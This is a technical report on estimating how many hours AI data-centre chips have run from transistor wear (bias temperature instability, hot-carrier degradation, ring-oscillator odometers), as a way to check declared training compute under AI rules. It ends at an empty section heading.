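# Estimating how long AI chips have run from physical wear, as a check on training compute

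## Chip-hours, training compute and the idea of a physical record of use

The transistors in a computer chip slow down slightly with use. Engineers already measure this slowing to catch worn chips that dealers pass off as new. An inspector might use the same kind of measurement to estimate how many hours an AI accelerator has run. (An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, usually a GPU in a data centre.) Those hours would help to check how much computing a company or a state says it has used for training. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a data-centre GPU. Existing work covers small test chips, microcontrollers and FPGAs (chips whose logic the owner can reconfigure after purchase). How far its results apply to accelerators is an open question.

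### Why rules count training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. Several laws set thresholds based on it. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), notes that the Californian count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later modifications as well as the original run. Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, also set a US federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

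Compute is worth counting partly because it has tracked what models can do. For that reason, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for checking rules on training, lists it among the properties of a training run that an inspector would want to know. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical reason. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that come from a handful of firms. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them affects little else.

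Compute is still a rough proxy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concede in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a cap on operations may miss the harms policymakers care about, and that better algorithms make a fixed cap easier to get around over time.

No international agreement appears to set such a cap yet. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has an enforcement or verification mechanism, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more issues.

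Shavit draws on the precedent of nuclear inspections. The same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors under the non-proliferation treaty have to check how states use equipment they may lawfully own. AI data centres pose a similar difficulty because the same hardware can be used to train permitted and forbidden models.

### Prover, verifier and compute accounting

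Research on this problem borrows two terms from computer security. The prover is the party whose chip use is being examined, and the verifier is the party examining it. In Baker and colleagues' setup, the prover could be a company or a government, and the verifier could be a government body or a third party. Shavit also assumes that the prover may gain from breaking the rule, but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Applied to wear, this means the prover would be willing to disguise a chip's history if the disguise left no trace.

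The prover declares what its chips have done. The verifier must then establish that the declared jobs ran as described and that nothing else ran. Compute accounting deals with the second task. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier estimates all the computing that a known set of chips has done, separately estimates how much of it the declared jobs explain, and compares the two. If the declared jobs explain a high enough fraction, too little computing is left over for a large undeclared training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes the same argument in chip-hours. A data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities, lets the verifier check it, and then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

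Wear could supply only the total in this comparison. It does not show which model a chip trained, or whether the chip was used for training at all rather than for answering users' queries. Wear also does not help with chips that the verifier has never found. Verification proposals treat hidden data centres as a separate problem, mostly one of tracking the supply of chips.

### From chip-hours to operations

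A chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies with duties under the AI Act, gives the identity that turns chip time into operations:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in operations, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, and H the peak rate of one chip in operations per second. U is the utilisation, the average fraction of that peak the chips reach. The product N × L, converted from seconds to hours, is the number of chip-hours.

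In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, according to its model card. The Commission uses a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation. Multiplying 370,000 hours by 3,600 seconds, by 989 × 10¹² and by 0.5 gives about 6.6 × 10²³ operations, which the Commission rounds down to 6.5 × 10²³. At the same peak rate and utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 5.6 million chip-hours.

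The 50 percent in that sum is an assumption, and it is the least certain number used. Baker and colleagues put the utilisation of AI chips at anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and implementation, and they see no simple way to deduce the rate of computation from physical measurements. Across that range, the same 370,000 hours could mean anything from less than 1.3 × 10²² operations to 1.2 × 10²⁴. The realistic range for training is much narrower, since developers commonly reach about 50 percent. The Commission asks companies for an estimate accurate to within 30 percent, which they can work out from their own logs.

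One way round the problem is for the verifier to assume that the prover ran its declared jobs efficiently. The chip-hours accounted for are then

declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose the verifier thinks that a competent team would have reached 60 percent utilisation on the Commission's example. The declared operations would then account for only about 308,000 of the 370,000 chip-hours, leaving about 62,000 unexplained even though the developer has hidden nothing. Assuming a lower utilisation removes that false alarm, but it also lets any prover whose software is better than the verifier believes use some chip-hours without declaring them. So even a perfect count of chip-hours would leave an error in the accounts, and any error in estimating the hours from wear would add to it.

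Chips also do work that companies don't have to legally count as training compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company must count the generation of private synthetic data for training, including samples it discards. It need not count model evaluations, exploratory experiments that only informed its researchers, or the recalculation of intermediate results to save memory. The uncounted work still takes chip time and wears the chips, so a total estimated from wear would exceed the legal figure even if the prover were honest. The verifier would therefore need declarations for everything the chips did.

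### Four meanings of age and use

Measuring a used chip might reveal any of four quantities. The table gives them for a hypothetical three-year-old H100.

| Quantity | Invented example | Why it differs from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Time since manufacture | 26,280 hours | (the calendar alone fixes it) |
| Hours powered | 20,000 hours | Shipping, storage, repairs |
| Hours computing | 12,000 hours | Idle time with the power on |
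| Operations done | 1.7 × 10²² | Peak rate, and a utilisation of 40 percent |

Compute accounting needs the quantities in the lower half of the table. In the Commission's identity, L is the number of hours spent computing. A verifier who used powered hours instead would overstate this prover's computing time by 8,000 hours, or two-thirds. The distinction between computing time and utilisation is partly a convention. If a chip waits half of every second for data from its neighbours, one can describe it as computing all the time at low utilisation or as idle half the time, and the product of hours and utilisation is the same. The distinction between powered and computing hours matters more for wear, because an idle chip still ages while it is under voltage.

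### Threshold voltage, ring oscillators and process variation

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current flows between two of its terminals, the source and the drain, when a voltage on a third terminal, the gate, draws charge into the silicon between them. A very thin insulating layer, the gate oxide, separates the gate from the silicon. The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which the switch turns on. The further the supply voltage exceeds the threshold, the larger the current and the faster it can charge the gate of the next transistor and switch it. Wear damages the oxide and its boundary with the silicon, leaving trapped charge that raises the threshold. In a chip with a 0.8 volt supply and a 0.3 volt threshold, a rise of 10 millivolts removes 2 percent of the 0.5 volt margin and slows the circuit by a similar amount. *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring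 on Embedded Systems* (Lanzieri, Martino and colleagues, 2023) identifies this rise as the main consequence of transistor wear.

Engineers can measure the slowing with a ring oscillator, a loop of an odd number of inverters. An inverter is a logic gate whose output is the opposite of its input. Because the number is odd, the loop never settles: a change travels round, arrives back inverted and sets off the opposite change. One full cycle takes two trips, so the frequency is 1 ÷ (2 × number of gates × delay per gate). With 51 gates and a delay of 10 picoseconds each, the frequency is about 980 million cycles a second. A counter that runs for one millisecond registers about 980,000 cycles when the chip is new and 9,800 fewer once the gates have slowed by 1 percent. The frequency shift is the percentage by which the oscillator has slowed since it was new. The cycles are easy to count, but temperature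 and supply voltage also change the frequency, so the tester has to control or correct for both.

It is hard to measure how much a chip has slowed since it was new, because new chips differ in speed. Impurity atoms settle in slightly different places in each transistor, and line widths and layer thicknesses vary across a wafer and between wafers. Engineers call these differences process variation. Suppose that new chips of some model differ from their average frequency by up to 3 percent either way, and that a year's work slows a chip by 1 percent. An inspector who finds a chip 1 percent below average then cannot tell whether it has been used for a year or was that slow when new. A record of each chip's original frequency would solve this problem, if the manufacturer made one and the verifier trusts it. Without a record, the tester can compare a heavily used circuit with a mostly idle one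 beside it on the same chip. Neighbouring circuits match more closely than separate chips do, but not exactly.

### Wear as a record of use

Chips wear out by several routes, and Lanzieri and colleagues describe four that come with ordinary use:

- Bias temperature instability (BTI) builds up while a voltage sits on a transistor's gate, goes faster in heat, and partly reverses when the voltage goes away.
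- Hot carrier degradation (HCD, or "hot carrier injection" in many papers) is damage to the gate oxide from energetic charge carriers, mostly at the moments when the transistor switches.
- Electromigration is the drift of metal atoms along a wire that carries a dense current, until the wire breaks or touches another.
- Oxide breakdown is the accumulation of defects in the gate oxide until current leaks through it and finally destroys the transistor.

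Bias temperature instability (BTI) and hot-carrier degradation (HCD) are the natural candidates for measuring use, since both gradually change a circuit's speed long before anything fails. BTI requires only an applied voltage, so it tracks powered hours more closely, while HCD requires switching, so it tracks computing hours more closely. Both depend on conditions such as temperature and supply voltage, and neither is a direct measure of the number of operations.

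Wear is attractive as a record of use because it accumulates without anyone keeping a log. Shavit's scheme relies on firmware in the chips that occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in memory. Shavit acknowledges that buyers already hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lack the security features the scheme needs and may be impossible to retrofit. An electricity meter records only the use that follows its installation, but a chip that ran for two years before an agreement came into force would still show wear from those years. A prover can also falsify a log without going near the chip, whereas falsifying wear means doing something physical to the silicon, such as heating it to speed up recovery from BTI.

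Most of the evidence on estimating use from wear comes from work on counterfeit chips. Dealers remove chips from discarded circuit boards, clean them, print new markings on them and sell them as new. These chips have already used up part of their lifespan, and the heat of removal may have damaged them, which is a serious problem for buyers who build aircraft or medical equipment. Buyers can't rely on the seller's paperwork, so they need a test that works on the chip alone. Researchers have developed such tests for chips with and without special wear sensors.

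A buyer only needs to know whether a chip has seen substantial use, and can reject it if it has. A verifier who finds an accelerator that has been used for years needs to know how long it ran, for example whether it was 10,000 hours or 12,000. Wear is fastest when a chip is new and slows down afterwards, so it is easier to detect that a chip has been used than to tell those two totals apart.

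## What physical models of transistor wear say about elapsed time

Chip designers model wear so they can leave enough margin for it. They choose a lifetime, often ten years, and calculate how much slower the transistors will be at the end. An inspector would have to work backwards from a measured slowdown to the hours of use that caused it. Errors matter much more in this direction. Transistors wear more slowly as they age, so a small difference in speed can mean a large difference in hours.

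### Wear from a held voltage

Digital circuits combine two kinds of transistor. A p-type transistor turns on when its gate voltage is low, and an n-type when it is high. An inverter contains one of each, so one of the two is on at almost any moment, and a powered chip therefore ages even when idle. BTI is usually worse in p-type transistors, where *Reliability of Miniaturized Transistors from the Perspective of Single-Defects* puts the density of charge traps at about ten times the n-type figure.

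BTI has two competing explanations, which Babu, Hu and colleagues (2025) set out in *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, a review of chip ageing. In the reaction–diffusion account, the damage happens at the boundary between the silicon and the gate oxide, where hydrogen atoms attach to silicon bonds that would otherwise be left open. While the transistor is on, positive charges in its channel react with these silicon–hydrogen bonds and break some of them. The hydrogen diffuses towards the gate, leaving broken bonds that can hold charge. When the stress stops, some of the hydrogen diffuses back and repairs broken bonds.

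In the trapping account, the oxide already contains defects. Each can capture a charge from the channel while the transistor is on and release it some time after the transistor turns off. In both accounts, the stuck charge opposes the gate voltage, raising the threshold voltage.

Trapping explains how quickly small transistors recover and reaction–diffusion does not, though some current models include both processes. In *The Paradigm Shift in Understanding the Bias Temperature Instability*, Grasser, Kaczer and colleagues (2011) counted bias temperature instability (BTI) among the most controversial topics in reliability research, and Lanzieri and colleagues still describe its mechanism as not fully understood. The uncertainty matters to an inspector because trapping and reaction–diffusion imply different rates of growth and recovery.

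### Wear from current

HCD occurs only when current flows. A charge carrier crossing the channel gains energy from the voltage between source and drain, and near the drain a few carriers have enough to enter the oxide or break a bond at its boundary. A single high-energy carrier can break a bond, or many lower-energy ones can make it vibrate until it breaks. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) simulated the second route in *Understanding Hot Carrier Reliability in FinFET Technology from Trap-based Approach*. (A FinFET is a transistor whose channel is a thin upright fin of silicon, the usual design in recent processors.) Three added electrons gave a silicon–hydrogen bond only 0.018 electronvolts (eV) of energy, while breaking one takes roughly 3 eV. A second hydrogen atom nearby lowered the barrier to 1.17 eV, so some bonds are much easier to break than others.

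In a logic circuit, a large current flows through a transistor only while its gate is switching, so Lanzieri and colleagues treat hot-carrier damage as proportional to switching frequency. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate the time under stress more exactly in *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators*, a simulation of a 14 nm chip. They multiply the total time by the share of clock cycles in which a transistor switches, by the share of a cycle that one switch takes, and by a correction for the changing voltage. They took the switching rates from a running neural network. Cells along one of the circuit's slowest paths switched in only 0.6 to 0.9 percent of cycles. If a switch took a tenth of a cycle, such a cell would be under stress for six to nine hours of a 10,000-hour run, before the voltage correction.

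But some HCD happens outside computing hours. Wang and colleagues found wear in FinFETs that are switched off but still have a voltage across them, and it gets worse as transistors shrink. FinFETs also shed heat poorly, so current warms the channel and speeds up both kinds of damage.

### The power law

Engineers usually compress all this into a compact model, a short formula with constants fitted to measurements. For a steady voltage, Babu and colleagues give

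ΔV = B × V^g × exp(−Ea/kT) × t^n

ΔV is the rise in threshold voltage, and B is a constant that depends on the manufacturing process. V is the gate voltage, and the exponent g sets how strongly voltage speeds up wear. T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.62 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin), and the activation energy Ea sets how strongly heat speeds up wear. In the last term, t is the time under stress and n is the time exponent. If the voltage is on for only part of the time, Babu and colleagues multiply by that fraction, the duty factor, raised to the power 0.35. A transistor under stress half the time wears 78 percent as much as one under constant stress.

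A small shift in a ring oscillator's frequency is roughly proportional to ΔV, so it follows the same law with a different constant. Researchers at imec, a Belgian chip laboratory, fitted a law of this form directly to the frequencies of 28 nm oscillators (Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues, 2024, *An In-Depth Study of Ring Oscillator Reliability under Accelerated Degradation and Annealing*).

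At n = 0.2, doubling the time raises the shift by only 15 percent. A chip reaches half of its ten-year shift within the first four months.

Published values for the constants vary a lot, partly because they come from different kinds of transistors. *Investigation of Negative Bias Temperature Instability Effect in Nano PDSOI PMOSFET* measured p-type transistors built on an insulating layer. *Degradation of Electrical Parameters of Power Semiconductor Devices* collects activation energies from earlier work and adds its own. Bernstein (2026), in *Hidden Order in the Apparent Chaos of Bias Temperature Instability*, reanalysed an older set of tests on ring oscillators in 16 nm FinFET chips.

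| Constant | Value | Chip or transistor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| n for BTI | 0.17 | Recent models | Babu and colleagues |
| n for BTI | 0.25 | Reaction–diffusion theory | Lanzieri and colleagues |
| n for BTI | 0.28 | Silicon-on-insulator transistor | *Investigation of Negative Bias Temperature Instability Effect in Nano PDSOI PMOSFET* |
| n for BTI | 0.19 to 0.36 | Three 16 nm FinFET oscillators | Bernstein |
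| n for HCD | 0.3 to 0.7 | Various technologies | Babu and colleagues |
| Ea for BTI | 0.019 to 0.58 eV | Earlier literature | *Degradation of Electrical Parameters of Power Semiconductor Devices* |
| Ea for BTI | 0.08 eV | 16 nm FinFET oscillators | Bernstein |
| g for BTI | About 4 | Simulated 14 nm AI accelerator | Calculated from Xie and colleagues |
| g for BTI | About 6 | 28 nm oscillators | Calculated from Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues |

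### From a shift back to hours

Write A for everything in the formula except the time term, so that ΔV = A × t^n. Solving for time gives

t = (ΔV/A)^(1/n)

or, in logarithms, ln t = (ln ΔV − ln A)/n. A small relative error in the shift therefore becomes about 1/n times as large in the hours. At n = 0.2 the multiplier is five. If an inspector reads the shift 5 percent too high, the estimated hours come out at 1.05⁵ = 1.28 times the true figure, or 28 percent too high. A reading 5 percent too low gives hours 23 percent too low. With n = 0.17, the 5 percent overestimate grows to 33 percent.

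If an oscillator has slowed by 2 percent, 5 percent of that shift is 0.1 percent of the frequency. A counter can easily resolve this, but the inspector would need to know the chip's original frequency to the same accuracy. Telling 10,000 hours from 12,000 is even harder. At n = 0.2 the two shifts differ by 3.7 percent, so a chip that had slowed by 2.00 percent after 10,000 hours would have slowed by 2.07 percent after 12,000.

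The exponent is uncertain too. Bernstein's three oscillators were adjacent on one die, at the same voltage and temperature, but had exponents of 0.19, 0.26 and 0.36. If an oscillator is known to slow by 1 percent in its first 1,000 hours and has now slowed by 1.5 percent, these exponents imply running times of about 8,400, 4,800 and 3,100 hours. Bernstein chose the three to illustrate the range in the data, and acknowledges that the choice of starting frequency, the stretch of data fitted and recovery can all affect the exponent. But the differences are larger than the numerical resolution of the fit, and Bernstein found similar differences throughout the data.

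HCD looks better suited to measuring time because its exponent is higher. At n = 0.5, a 5 percent error in the shift produces only a 10 percent error in the hours, double that of the shift. This advantage may shrink in old FinFETs. Wang and colleagues split HCD into one part that levels off and two that grow with the logarithm of time, and found that the logarithmic parts become more important as stress continues. Under logarithmic growth, the error multiplier rises with age and passes five once the stress has lasted about 150 times the law's starting time constant.

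### Temperature

Heat speeds up BTI, so an inspector who assumes too low a temperature will attribute the extra wear to extra hours. If a chip averaged 65 °C but the inspector believes it averaged 60 °C, the higher temperature raises the shift by only 5.3 percent, assuming an activation energy of 0.1 eV. At n = 0.2, that adds 29 percent to the estimated hours.

The size of this error depends on the activation energy, and published figures are easy to misread. Those in the table describe how the shift at a fixed time changes with temperature. Other studies fit the time needed to reach a fixed shift, which gives an energy 1/n times larger if n is constant. *Degradation of Electrical Parameters of Power Semiconductor Devices* uses both methods on overlapping measurements and gets 0.13 to 0.14 eV from the shifts but 0.4 to 0.99 eV from the times. This distinction probably also explains much of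 Bernstein's main result. The conventional analysis of the 16 nm data gave 0.49 eV, and including each oscillator's measured exponent reduced this to 0.08 eV.

An inspector is estimating a time, so they need the larger kind of activation energy. If a chip ran at 65 °C but the inspector assumes 60 °C, the estimated hours will be 23 percent too high at an energy of 0.4 eV and 67 percent too high at 0.99 eV. These figures assume a single energy, but the measurements in *Degradation of Electrical Parameters* curve slightly where a single energy would give a straight line, which suggests that the defects have a spread of energies.

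Even an accurate average temperature would not be enough to estimate running time from wear, because hot hours cause more wear than cool ones. With the constants from the first example, a chip that spends half its time at 50 °C and half at 80 °C wears as much as one that runs 26 percent longer at a steady 65 °C. The inspector therefore needs the chip's temperature history, and those records belong to the prover.

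HCD is harder to correct for temperature. Wang and colleagues found that its activation energy varies with operating voltage, and that in n-type FinFETs at some voltages the sign of the activation energy changes as the chip gets hotter. Heat can therefore slow this wear or speed it up.

### Voltage

Xie and colleagues calculated ten years of wear for their simulated accelerator at two fixed supply voltages. Without recovery, BTI raised the threshold voltage by 62.2 millivolts at 0.90 V and by 103.4 millivolts at 1.02 V. A 13 percent higher supply voltage produced 66 percent more wear, which corresponds to a voltage exponent g of about 4. After 60 milliseconds of stress, the 28 nm oscillators had slowed by about 0.03 percent at 1.0 V and about 5 percent at 2.4 V, which gives a somewhat higher g, close to 6.

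The inversion raises the voltage to the power g/n, which is about 20 for g = 4 and n = 0.2. If a chip ran at 0.91 V and the inspector assumes 0.90 V, the estimated hours are about 25 percent too high. Hot-carrier damage can be even more sensitive to voltage. In the same simulation, it roughly doubled in n-type transistors between the two simulated voltages, from 50.5 to 105.2 millivolts. *Implications of Burn-In Stress on NBTI Degradation* (2015) also describes BTI in p-type transistors as depending less on voltage and more on temperature than hot-carrier damage in n-type ones.

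Some chips use adaptive voltage scaling to compensate for aging. When sensors on the chip detect that its slowest circuits are about to become too slow for the clock, the chip raises its supply voltage by a small step. The higher voltage restores the speed but also accelerates wear, so the next step comes sooner. In Xie and colleagues' simulation, the supply rose from 0.90 to 1.02 V over ten years in steps of 10 millivolts. The p-type shift reached 105.3 millivolts, compared with 73.1 at a constant 0.90 V. At n = 0.2, an inspector who used the constant-voltage model would estimate about sixty years of use instead of ten. The inspector would also have to measure the chip at a fixed voltage, because the voltage increases keep wear from showing in its working speed. The supply setting might also be evidence of wear, since it rises only when the chip has slowed.

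Wear can begin before a chip is sold, because manufacturers sometimes run new chips at raised voltage and temperature to make the weak ones fail early. With the constants above, ten hours of this burn-in at 30 percent over the normal voltage would cause as much BTI as about 2,000 hours of ordinary use. If the maker recorded the "original" frequency after burn-in, that baseline would already include the fast early part of the wear. In the power law without recovery, the chip would then slow less than a third as much over the next 10,000 hours as a completely fresh chip would. An inspector who did not know about the burn-in would estimate about 30 hours of use instead of 10,000. Real chips recover somewhat between the factory and the data centre, so the actual error would be smaller, but the inspector still needs to know when the maker took the first reading.

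The conditions in each row of the next table produce the same BTI shift, with n = 0.2, Ea = 0.1 eV and g = 4.06. Xie and colleagues' two voltages imply this value of g.

| Hours under stress | Supply voltage | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 0.90 V | 55 °C |
| 10,000 | 0.90 V | 60 °C |
| 7,700 | 0.90 V | 65 °C |
| 6,400 | 0.92 V | 60 °C |
| 3,900 | 0.92 V | 70 °C |

A single BTI reading cannot distinguish these chips. The duty factor is also unknown. In Xie and colleagues' workload, it was between 0.4 and 0.6 for most cells along a slow path. Assuming 0.5 for a transistor whose true duty factor was 0.6 would add 38 percent to the estimated hours. Measuring a second kind of wear that responds differently to heat, voltage and switching could rule out some of the combinations, and designers of purpose-built monitors rely on this.

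### Recovery

BTI starts to reverse as soon as the stress stops. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues stressed oscillators at 2.4 V, far above their normal 0.9 V, until they had slowed by about 40 percent, then measured their recovery for 100 seconds at normal voltage and room temperature. Recovery was visible within a few milliseconds, but it was slowing by the end, and much of the damage remained. Oscillators designed to wear mainly through HCD barely recovered over the same interval.

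Puschkarsky, Reisinger and colleagues (2018) explain the pattern defect by defect in *Fast acquisition of activation energy maps using temperature ramps for lifetime modeling*. Each defect has a capture time, which is how long it typically takes to fill under stress, and an emission time, which is how long it typically takes to empty afterwards. The shift at any moment is the combined effect of the defects whose capture time is shorter than the period of stress and whose emission time is longer than the period since the stress ended. Suppose a defect takes a month to fill and a week to empty. If two chips each ran for a year, the defect will probably still contribute to the shift in one that stopped yesterday, but not in one that stopped two months ago.

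The emission times cover an enormous range. Puschkarsky and colleagues tested 130 nm p-type transistors, using heat to speed up recovery so that they could follow the equivalent of more than ten years at 100 °C. The threshold kept recovering throughout, with no change of slope on a logarithmic time scale. An inspector therefore could not say that recovery was over, however long they waited. A fixed waiting period would still help because the ratio of times matters, so a ten-minute uncertainty that is serious one minute after shutdown becomes trivial a day later.

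A chip stored for an unknown time is a harder case. For example, if it loses 2 percent of its shift with each tenfold increase in time since shutdown, it loses 6 percent between one hour and 1,000 hours, and the estimated hours of use fall by 27 percent. Storage temperature also matters, because heat shortens emission times.

Chips in service recover between jobs. *Modeling and Predicting Transistor Aging under Workload Dependency using Machine Learning* (Genssler, Barkam and colleagues, 2022) notes that most models allow recovery only at zero volts, although measurements show that lowering the voltage is enough to start it. An accelerator that lowers its voltage when idle could therefore recover without being switched off. Wear lost in a short break returns quickly once stress resumes. In the measurements in *Phenomenological Findings*, it had returned before the transistor's total stress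 time had grown tenfold, and the breaks did not change the time exponent. A reading taken after a long run therefore contains little information about short interruptions.

Even a small amount of recovery can greatly change the estimate of elapsed time. Including recovery in the model reduced the ten-year BTI shift in Xie and colleagues' accelerator from 62.2 to 54.9 millivolts at constant voltage. An inspector who measured the lower shift and used the model without recovery would estimate a little over five years instead of ten. Lanzieri and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether the damage can reverse completely. Results from older chips also may not carry over to newer ones. One comparison in *Degradation Measurement and Modelling under Ageing in a 16 nm FinFET FPGA* found that recovery played a bigger part in a flat 20 nm transistor than in a 14 nm FinFET.

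### Random variation in wear

Identical transistors under identical stress age differently because each contains only a few defects. *SMART* (Esshaghi, Es'haghi and colleagues, 2026) uses a common statistical model of this variation. The number of active defects in a transistor follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. Each defect raises the threshold voltage by a random amount from an exponential distribution, so small increases are common and large ones are rare. The average increase per defect is inversely proportional to the transistor's area, so smaller transistors vary more.

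If a transistor has N active defects on average, the standard deviation of its total shift is √(2/N) times the mean. For ten active defects, that is a spread of 45 percent. A ring oscillator averages over its gates, so one with 51 such p-type transistors has about 510 active defects and a spread of 6 percent. At n = 0.2, this still means a spread of about 30 percent in the estimated hours. Averaging forty such oscillators would reduce the spread to 1 percent in the shift and 5 percent in the hours. An accelerator has room for thousands of oscillators, so this source of error is manageable if the inspector can measure enough of them. Averaging does not correct errors in the assumed temperature or voltage, which distort all the readings in the same direction.

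In the Poisson model, chance mainly determines the size of each oscillator's shift, but Bernstein's oscillators also differed in how fast the shift grew. This complicates averaging, because an average of power laws with different exponents is not a power law. The highest exponents increasingly dominate over time. An inspector would therefore have to calibrate the average curve at several ages instead of extrapolating from one.

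*SMART* speeds up such calculations, cutting analysis time by about 95 percent with an average error of 1.63 percent. That error is relative to a slower simulation of standard test circuits, not to measurements of worn chips.

### Simulations of neural-network hardware

The data an AI accelerator processes also affect how parts of its circuits wear. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Building Reliable Arithmetic Multipliers Under NBTI Aging and Process Variations*, simulated multipliers, the circuits that perform most of a neural network's computation. Stress was nearly uniform across the transistors of an adder but very uneven across those of a multiplier. Because A × B equals (−A) × (−B), flipping both signs leaves the product unchanged but puts different transistors under stress. Adding a small circuit that controlled when to flip the signs extended the multiplier's lifetime by up to 75 percent.

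Lifetime in that simulation ends when the current through any one transistor has halved, so the result describes the most worn transistor better than the average one. It still shows that equal hours of multiplication can leave unequal wear. At n = 0.2, a 75 percent longer life corresponds to only about 11 percent less wear at the same age. If an inspector timed a path through the multipliers, the delay would depend on the data processed as well as the hours run. A separate oscillator avoids this, but its duty factor depends on whether it runs continuously, sits idle with voltage applied, or is switched off with the rest of the chip.

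Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026) simulated a complete neural network built in 14 nm FinFET hardware to study wrong answers from ageing chips in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*. They point out that the same threshold shift slows a circuit more at a lower supply voltage. For a transistor with a 0.3 V threshold, a rise of 25 millivolts uses up 5 percent of the margin between supply and threshold at a supply of 0.8 V, and 8.3 percent at 0.6 V. An inspector could therefore make wear easier to detect by testing at low voltage. This would reduce the effect of counting errors, but it would not solve the problem of an unknown starting point, because the effect of threshold differences present when the chip was new would grow by a similar factor.

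### Working without the maker's data

The foundry, the company that manufactures the chip, holds most of the constants needed to convert a shift into hours. According to Genssler and colleagues, foundries keep their calibrated wear models secret because the parameters reveal details of materials and process. Chip designers instead get worst-case figures, which assume constant stress at the highest voltage. These figures are safe for setting margins, but using them in an inspection would underestimate the hours, because a given shift takes less time to develop if wear is assumed to be faster than it really is.

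The difference between two published simulations gives an idea of how much calibration would have to correct. Sarmadi and colleagues put the ten-year shift at about 50 millivolts, while Xie and colleagues calculate 73.1 millivolts over the same period for p-type transistors at constant voltage with recovery. Both teams modelled 14 nm FinFETs, but at different voltages and with different assumptions about stress. At n = 0.2, an inspector who measured a 50 millivolt shift would estimate that the chip had run for ten years using the first model and about 18 months using the second.

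Genssler and colleagues propose that a foundry train a machine-learning model to imitate its physical model of transistor wear, then release only the imitation to keep the details of the original secret. In their tests, which compared the imitation with simulated wear at a single temperature, 90 °C, the average error was as low as 1.7 percent. An error of that size in the threshold shift would mean an error of about 9 percent in the estimated hours at n = 0.2, on top of any error from the physical model. They intended the imitation for designers, but a verifier could also ask a foundry for one.

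Without the foundry's help, comparisons are on firmer ground than absolute figures. If two chips of the same model ran under the same conditions, the process constant, voltage and temperature cancel, and

t₁/t₂ = (ΔV₁/ΔV₂)^(1/n)

If two chips have run under the same conditions, the exponent n is the only unknown parameter needed to compare their hours from their shifts. A verifier who had logged one chip's hours from the start could use it as a reference for its neighbours. At n = 0.2, a neighbour with 4 percent more shift would have run about 22 percent longer. The verifier would need to know both chips' starting frequencies, and the prover would have to show that their conditions were the same. Large differences in hours are easier to establish. With the same exponent, a chip with 20,000 hours has 1.8 times the shift of one with 1,000, a difference that would be detectable despite moderate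 errors in temperature.

A verifier could also buy the same model of chip and measure its wear directly. At normal voltage and temperature, calibrating for three years of use takes three years. Reliability engineers save time by raising both, but the result then depends on the formula they use to convert back to normal conditions. In some models, such as the one in *The NBTI Time Exponent*, wear grows exponentially with the electric field instead of as a power of the voltage. The two kinds of formula can agree closely over the range of a test and still differ well below it. Extrapolating to longer periods raises the same problem. Wang and colleagues compared several models of hot-carrier wear and found that all fitted the short-term measurements well but diverged widely over long periods.

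## Laboratory tests of circuits built to record use

Hours of use would be easier to estimate from wear if the chip contained a circuit designed to wear in a known way. Engineers have been building such circuits, known as on-chip odometers, since at least 2007. Most consist of ring oscillators that a tester can stress and time separately from the rest of the chip. Nearly all the tests so far used small test chips or simulations, and in them engineers made much more progress on measuring wear than on converting it into hours.

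### The silicon odometer

*Silicon odometer* (2007), from the University of Minnesota, put two ring oscillators on one chip. One runs at a raised voltage and wears, while the other stays unstressed as a reference. The circuit samples one oscillator's output at intervals set by the other, which produces a signal at the beat frequency, the difference between their frequencies.

A small change in the stressed oscillator's speed causes a much larger percentage change in the length of the beat. Suppose the reference runs at 1,000 MHz and the stressed oscillator started at 990 MHz. The difference is 10 MHz, so the reference completes 100 cycles in each beat. If wear slows the stressed oscillator by 0.01 percent, to 989.9 MHz, the difference grows to 10.1 MHz and a beat lasts only 99 cycles. A counter can register that one-cycle change within 0.1 microseconds. Counting the stressed oscillator's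 own cycles would take 10,000 cycles, or about 10 microseconds, to show a shortfall of one.

If two frequencies differ by a fraction d, a beat lasts about 1/d cycles, and a change of one cycle in its length corresponds to a slowing of about d². The Minnesota test chip, made in a 130 nm process, had a resolution of 0.02 percent. Its designers said its timing resolution was fifty times finer than that of earlier techniques.

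Keane and Kim (2011) explain in *Transistor Aging* that the measurement had to be fast because some of the BTI recovers within tens of microseconds of the end of stress, while an ordinary frequency count takes a large fraction of a second. An inspector who arrives hours after shutdown has already missed that part and can count for as long as necessary. The reference oscillator is more useful to an inspector than the beat, because drifts in temperature and supply voltage change both oscillators' frequencies by roughly the same amount and mostly cancel.

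### Separating BTI from hot-carrier wear

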